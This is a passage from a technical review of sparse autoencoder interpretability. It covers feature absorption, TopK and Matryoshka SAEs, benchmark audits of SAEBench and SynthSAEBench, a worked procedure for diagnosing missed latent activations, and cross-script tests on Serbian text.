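The zero is weaker evidence against absorption than it looks, because the method requires one latent to dominate. If several latents share the capitalisation direction, it will find nothing, even on tokens where the main latent is inactive. Its results also depend on how well the model does the task. For first letters, the absorption rate it measured rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the rate from the projection metric stayed at about 60%. The post has not been peer reviewed,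 has enough data for only one property, covers only one family of SAEs, and describes the 12% as only marginally above chance. Its results are a good reason not to compare absorption rates from different metrics, but they don't show which of the two metrics is right.

### The TopK budget

Huang and colleagues found that rare latents in TopK SAEs survive paraphrasing less often as *k* grows. They attribute the decline to the cut-off between the latents that the encoder keeps and those it discards. At *k* = 32, the last kept score and the first discarded one differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of texts. This share rose to 27% at *k* = 64 and 54% at *k* = 128, and dictionary width made almost no difference to it.

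Of the firing latents closest to the cut-off, 94.1% did not fire on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One rare latent held rank 128, the last place available, and dropped to rank 155 on a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. The larger *k* improved reconstruction, with the error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest SAE.

This need not contradict the absorption results, where a higher L0 means fewer misses, because the tests start from different texts. A sensitivity test for a concept starts from instances of the concept, so extra firings can only raise the score. The paraphrase test starts from texts on which the latent already fires. A larger *k* adds more weak firings, and if some of these are false, there is no reason to expect them to recur on a paraphrase. The paraphrase score would then fall because of lower specificity, without any new missed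 instances. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the lost firings correspond to concepts that a person would recognise.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about Huang and colleagues' results. They average a text's activations over all its tokens before running the SAE on a paraphrase pair, although the SAE learned to reconstruct single tokens. They also note that at high *k* the last kept score is often negative, in which case the ReLU, not the rank cut-off, sets the latent to zero.

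They tried several changes to training. The table shows some of them for SAEs with 12,288 latents and a *k* of 128.

| Training method | Sensitivity of rare latents to paraphrase | Reconstruction error | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Reward the same set of latents on both texts | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Widen the gap at the cut-off everywhere | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
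| Rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Rank stabilisation adds a penalty when a latent that fires on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cut-off. As many latents score close to the cut-off as before, and the penalty changes only which latents stay above it. Widening the gap at the cut-off for all latents quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced sensitivity.

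The gain was smaller on new texts, where rank stabilisation raised the score from 0.467 to 0.555. The method also transferred poorly to other models, gaining 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and losing 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the gain may come from the SAE using the same latents for more texts of every kind, rather than from recovering missed instances. Huang and colleagues report that the retention of latents on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, while the gap between this figure and the one for a mismatched paraphrase hardly changed, going from 0.238 to 0.248. If the gap is the difference between the two figures, retention on mismatched paraphrases rose by 5.5 points, nearly as much as the 6.5 points for true paraphrases. Measuring specificity before and after the change would show whether the latents had become less selective.

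### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct its input several times, each time with a larger set of its latents. The smallest set might contain the first thousand latents, the next might add several thousand more, and the last contains the whole dictionary. The loss sums the errors of all these reconstructions, which pushes common, general concepts into the first latents.

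This counteracts absorption when the general latent is in a small set and the specific one is not. In the toy example, suppose that a set contains the latent for feature 0 but not the merged latent. On an input with both features, the set's squared error is 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it does not. Not firing therefore adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by at most 0.59λ, and λ was only 0.00003 in the toy model. If the two latents are in the same sets, however, nothing discourages absorption between them.

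Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven designs they compared. They report margins of 30 to 40% over other designs on absorption and on one measure of how well an SAE separates concepts. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same L0. Their advantage held mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200, and above that range they were often no better than other designs.

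The design doesn't remove the problem entirely. In a comment under the announcement of SAEBench by Karvonen and colleagues, Chanin writes that the design assumes a narrow SAE perfectly reconstructs the general features in a hierarchy, which seems to be incorrect. A narrow SAE has an incentive to mix correlated features, because each latent has to represent as much as it can. If a single latent had to reconstruct both features of the toy model, the squared error, ignoring the penalty and the constants, would be lowest with a decoder vector that includes about 0.24 of feature 1 for every unit of feature 0. The latent would fire on all instances of feature 0 but would always add some of feature 1, which later latents would have to correct.

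### Scoring latents against known features

*SynthSAEBench* needs no probe to determine which features are present. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees. A child feature can occur only if its parent does, and at most one child of a parent occurs at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The features' directions overlap slightly, and the most common features occur hundreds of times as often as the rarest. The benchmark's SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features.

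*SynthSAEBench* matches each latent to the feature closest to its decoder vector, then computes the latent's specificity, sensitivity and F1 for that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, with a specificity of 98.0% and a sensitivity of 96.8%. The activations therefore contained almost all the information needed to detect the features, and the SAEs lost some of it. The comparison somewhat favors the SAEs because their F1 is averaged over latents, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower it.

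Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased sensitivity and reduced specificity, as it did for first letters in Gemma. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee good latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores despite poor reconstruction.

The F1 score does not separate absorption from other causes, and matching by decoder vector can hide absorption. After full absorption in the toy model, the latent for feature 0 has an F1 of 0.89. The merged latent's decoder vector is equally close to both features, so it could be matched to either. Its F1 is 1 if it is matched to feature 1, but its sensitivity is only 20% if it is matched to feature 0. A more direct test would compare how often a parent's latent fires with and without a child present. This is easy to count because the features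 are known.

Artificial data also favours SAEs in one respect, because every feature is a straight line in activation space by construction, and some concepts in real models may not be. The paper presents its results as a lower bound on how hard the problem is. An SAE that can't recover features in artificial data is unlikely to recover them in a language model, but success on artificial data would not guarantee success in a language model.

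### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* in a 2026 audit of six SAEBench metrics. The audit tested whether each metric gives the same score when rerun with another random seed, agrees with the known quality of SAEs on artificial data, and can distinguish SAEs during training.

The paper recommends abandoning two metrics that set groups of latents to zero and measure the effect on probes. With groups of 500 latents, both scores got worse as an SAE trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With groups of 50, one of the metrics had an average score of 0.094, but two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to be conclusive. The detection score was much steadier and needed a difference of 0.016.

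Scores varied little between training runs, but most still didn't reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found them best on five of eight metrics, including the two that Chanin advises against. Matryoshka SAEs also lead on *SynthSAEBench*, which is independent evidence for them, though it comes from artificial data.

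The audit did not cover the absorption score. Chanin, who helped implement the score for SAEBench, explains in a footnote that it is meant to diagnose a specific failure, not to measure general quality. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a ranking of quality metrics, but as a result the audit does not estimate how much the score changes between runs or how small a difference between two SAEs it can detect. Researchers who choose an SAE for its low absorption need both figures, and could get the first by running the score several times on the same SAE.

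## Telling a wrong label from a faulty latent

For reasons other than absorption, a latent can also fail to fire on something that a yardstick counts as an instance. The yardstick may be wrong about the text, the latent may have fired one token later, or the label may be broader than what the latent responds to. The latent itself is faulty only if none of these three explanations holds. All four cases lower a sensitivity score in the same way, so a tester has to examine the misses to tell them apart.

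### Sorting 100 misses

A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Read a random sample of the misses and decide whether the concept is really there. Read some of the firings too.
2. Check whether the latent fires on a neighbouring token.
3. List the other latents that are active at each remaining miss, and calculate how much each adds along the silent latent's decoder vector.
4. Look for a property that the remaining misses share, and count how often the correct firings have it.
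5. Rewrite the label to exclude that property.
6. Test the new label on texts that played no part in writing it.

Suppose a latent is labeled "earthquakes" and an LLM judge marks 400 tokens in a sample as referring to an earthquake. The latent fires on 300 of these and on 60 tokens that the judge didn't mark, so its sensitivity is 75% and specificity is 83%. The tester reads all 100 misses.

| Source | Misses | What the tester finds | Sensitivity after correction |
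|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | 20 | The judge took metaphors literally, as in "tremors on Wall Street" | 300/380 = 79% |
| Token position | 30 | The tokenizer splits words like "temblor", and the latent fires only on the last piece | 300/350 = 86% |
| Label | 35 | The text explains earthquakes in general and doesn't report one | 285/300 = 95% |
| Latent | 15 | Nine are the word "aftershock", which has its own latent, and six have no explanation | Still 95% |

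The 30 split words drop out of the count because the 300 correct firings already include the latent's firing on each word's last piece. The new label, "a particular earthquake that happened", removes 35 misses, but it also excludes 15 texts on which the latent fires. Those become false firings, and specificity drops to 79%. F1 rises only from 0.85 to 0.86.

How much each correction improves sensitivity depends on the order in which the tester makes them. If the tester had rewritten the label first, sensitivity would have risen by 6 points instead of 9. The number of misses from each source is therefore more informative than the gain in the score. When a latent has thousands of misses and the tester reads a random 100, the counts are estimates. A count of 15 would mean that between 9% and 23% of all misses come from the latent.

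Reading only the misses would bias the result, because the tester would find only the judge errors that had lowered the score. If 30 of the 300 firings judged correct also turned out to be on metaphors, sensitivity after the first two corrections would be 84% instead of 86%, and specificity 75% instead of 83%.

The third step comes before the label is rewritten for a reason. "Particular earthquakes, but not aftershocks" would fit the firings very well, and a tester who wrote that label would never notice the latent for "aftershock". The calculation for another latent *j* is

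$$f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot d_i)$$

where *i* is the silent latent. The activation matters as much as the overlap between the decoder vectors. The latent for "short" could absorb the first letter because it fired so strongly, although the S direction alone would give its decoder vector and the general S latent's a similarity of only about 0.07. This may help to explain why Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to the closest other decoder vector, although their scores from ten texts per latent are noisy enough to hide a weak relation.

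In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a tool for sorting latents in a similar way and apply it to an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. The user first compares pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors, to find pairs that split a concept without a clear distinction. To judge one of the remaining latents, the user reads 20 passages on which it fired and checks whether labels from three language models fit them. If the labels are bad, the user decides whether they omit a surface pattern, omit the topic or tone, or fail because the latent has no coherent pattern to describe. A classifier trained on these decisions sorts the latents the user has not judged.

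The tool is better at finding bad labels than missed instances. It uses passages where the latent fired and random passages where it didn't, so it would probably rate the "earthquakes" latent as well explained. By default, it also compares only pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.40, so it could miss a case like "short".

### Why a rewritten label needs new data

Let *h* be the number of instances on which the latent fires and *m* the number it misses. If a narrower label drops a share *a* of the first group and a share *b* of the second, the scores become

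$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + m(1-b)} \qquad \text{new specificity} = (1-a) \times \text{old specificity}$$

Sensitivity rises whenever *b* is larger than *a*. A random narrowing would drop equal shares and leave sensitivity unchanged, but a tester who narrows the label by reading the misses will always pick a property that is more common among the misses. In the example, *b* is 70% (35 of the 50 misses left after the first two corrections) and *a* is 5%. The second formula shows that specificity can't rise.

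The tester could keep adding exceptions, for "aftershock" and for whatever the last six passages happen to contain. Sensitivity would reach 100% on the old sample without lowering specificity any further. On a new sample, the six made-up exceptions would be useless, and there would be other unexplained misses. Even the reasonable label will usually do somewhat worse on new data. If the latent fired on 270 of 300 new instances, the better estimate of its sensitivity would be 90%, not 95%, since the tester chose the label to fit the first sample. The judge must also apply the label without seeing where the latent fires, because otherwise the label "text that activates this latent" would score 100% on any data.

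Automatic relabelling doesn't always test whether a label is too broad. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses SAE latents to find kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels a group of examples and then, in a second round, keeps the label, replaces it or rejects the group as incoherent. The researchers corrected some of the remaining labels by hand and discarded latents that no label fitted. This process removes labels that don't fit the examples, but it would keep a label that fits them and also fits much other text.

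The agent in *From Input to Output* has a better safeguard. For each label, a language model writes one set of texts that should activate the latent and another set, just outside the label, that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, and a label passes only if both rates are at least 80%. A label that is too broad fails on the first set because the latent doesn't fire on some of the texts, and one that is too narrow fails on the second because the latent does. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the average score for 100 latents rose from 82.1% to 91.4%.

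Some of that rise may not be real, because the agent returns the best label it has found. If a label has a true sensitivity of 80% and a tester scores it on ten new texts per round, it has a 38% chance of scoring 90% or more in a single round, and a 99% chance of doing so in at least one of ten rounds. The agent also recalculates the firing threshold for each label, so two labels for the same latent may be tested against different thresholds. Scoring the final label once more, on fresh texts and with a fixed threshold, would remove both problems.

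Successfully rewriting a label can show that the old label was wrong and the latent was working. *SAEExplainer* replaced Neuronpedia's "web development" label with one that named specific objects in the programming language Dart, and texts written from the new label activated the latent strongly. However, this test can't show whether the new label leaves out other things that activate the latent.

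### The same sentence in two scripts

Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple program can convert one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this to change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning. Karne uses 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each also has a paraphrase, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and checked by native speakers, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison.

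Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents fired on the last token of each sentence. The main test uses latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and whose Neuronpedia labels describe content rather than form. A latent that tracks the content should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these latents did not.

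| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents miss Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and they miss Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. Two smaller Gemma models show the same pattern. Karne selected the latents for firing on English and Russian, which somewhat biases the comparison with those languages against Serbian but doesn't affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts.

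A latent labeled "mice" fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Cyrillic version. The label names the right concept but not the languages and scripts in which the latent detects it. Someone using a latent to detect violent content would not learn from its label that it might miss the same content in another script. Karne suggests that these misses result from the makeup of the training data. English makes up 40–45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian is more often written in Latin than in Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the forms of text become rarer, although four forms are too few to rule out other explanations.

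Karne read 60 of the misses and found that the label described the latent's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but that the concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 25 cases, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain its concept. For example, a latent labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Judged by the label, the English and Russian firings in these cases are false, and the lack of firing in Serbian is correct. We can't correct the table by multiplying it by 58%, because Karne checked only misses, and the concept may be absent from some of the hits as well. The check was also small, and Karne, the only annotator, knew the layer and script of each miss.

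Token position could also explain a missed activation. The study looks only at the last token, so a latent for mice could have fired on the Serbian word for "mice" but not on the last token. When comparing whole sets of active latents, Karne tried averaging over all tokens or taking the maximum, but these methods separated related sentences from unrelated ones less cleanly. For a single latent with a known label, checking every token would be simple.

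Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts (1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53), which Karne takes as a sign that the failure lies in the latents. But the labels have little influence on these figures, because they are used only to exclude latents whose labels describe form, and leaving out that filter made no real difference. The study therefore shows convincingly that latents respond unevenly to the same content, but is less informative about how good the labels are. Karne proposes drawing labelling examples from several languages, or flagging latents that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has tested neither.

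### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, varied the kind of instance rather than surface features like language and script. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. In SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about short passages, a question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer. They used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the latents whose value on the last token best predicted answerability, then tested those latents on four other datasets.

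The best latents were right on about 80% of SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe trained on the model's activations. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, transfer to other datasets ranged from almost random to better than the probe. Several latents did well on equations, where an unanswerable item contains an undefined variable. A few matched the probe on IDK, a dataset much like SQuAD, and a few did reasonably well on questions about celebrities, where an unanswerable item asks about an invented person. The latents did badly on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions.

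When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a suitable latent, with an accuracy above 80%. But in the earlier of the two layers they studied, the latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those selected using SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved the results on SQuAD but not on other datasets. Rewording the instructions in the prompt had little effect, so a test that varied only the wording would have missed the problem.

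A researcher who found a latent through SQuAD might reasonably label it "unanswerable question", and its failures on other data would then seem to be faults in the latent. A narrower label, such as "the passage doesn't contain the answer", would explain a failure on celebrities but not the one on BoolQ, where the passage also lacks the answer. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the training objective and feature splitting cause the failures. The accuracies don't give a sensitivity for any of these latents, because they combine missed instances with false alarms and the main results use the latents' values before the activation function. The problem isn't specific to SAEs, since the probes also transferred unevenly, and the one trained on SQuAD did badly on celebrities, where some latents did better. The model may have no single representation of answerability for either method to find.

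### Misses that no label explains

Some misses will remain after every correction, like the last six in the earthquake example. They may be defects of the latent, or the latent may track a distinction that the model makes and people have not named, in which case "earthquakes" only approximates the model's category.

Absorption is the best evidence for defects, because the model has the information and the latent fails to fire only because that lowers the training loss. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity declines as SAEs get wider, which also suggests defects. The model was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the SAEs, although wider ones might also pick up finer distinctions that the model really makes.

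Their blind test with human annotators can't distinguish a faulty latent from one that tracks a distinction its label doesn't name, because the texts the latent misses would look like real examples in both cases.

The latent that fires on base64 encodings of readable text shows that a latent can track a distinction its label doesn't name. A tester with the label "base64" would have counted its failure to fire on other base64 strings as a defect until someone decoded them. A latent may also track what comes next in the text more closely than what is already there. *From Input to Output* compared what activates a latent with what the latent makes the model more likely to write. A language model judged the two to differ in meaning for 70.7% of the latents with reliable descriptions of both. For instance, a latent that fires on cats might promote words like "cute". It would then make some sense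 for the latent to miss a text about feline anatomy, but the study did not test whether such latents miss instances in this pattern.

Training a second SAE on the same activations helps tell a wrong label from a faulty latent. If the second SAE has a similar latent that fires on the instances the first one missed, the first latent was faulty. If neither latent fires on those instances, the result is ambiguous, because the same training objective can produce the same absorption in both SAEs.

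A more direct check compares effects on the model's output. At each miss, the tester finds the latents that supply the concept's direction, removes that contribution, and compares the change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the original latent where it does fire. The latent for "short" affects the logit for S just as a latent for S-words should, so the S-word latent's failure to fire on "short" corresponds to no distinction in the model. For split Arabic letters, the model has to predict different tokens after a first byte than after a complete letter, so it treats the two cases differently. As a first step towards such a comparison for Serbian, Karne suggests finding out which latents fire when the expected ones don't.
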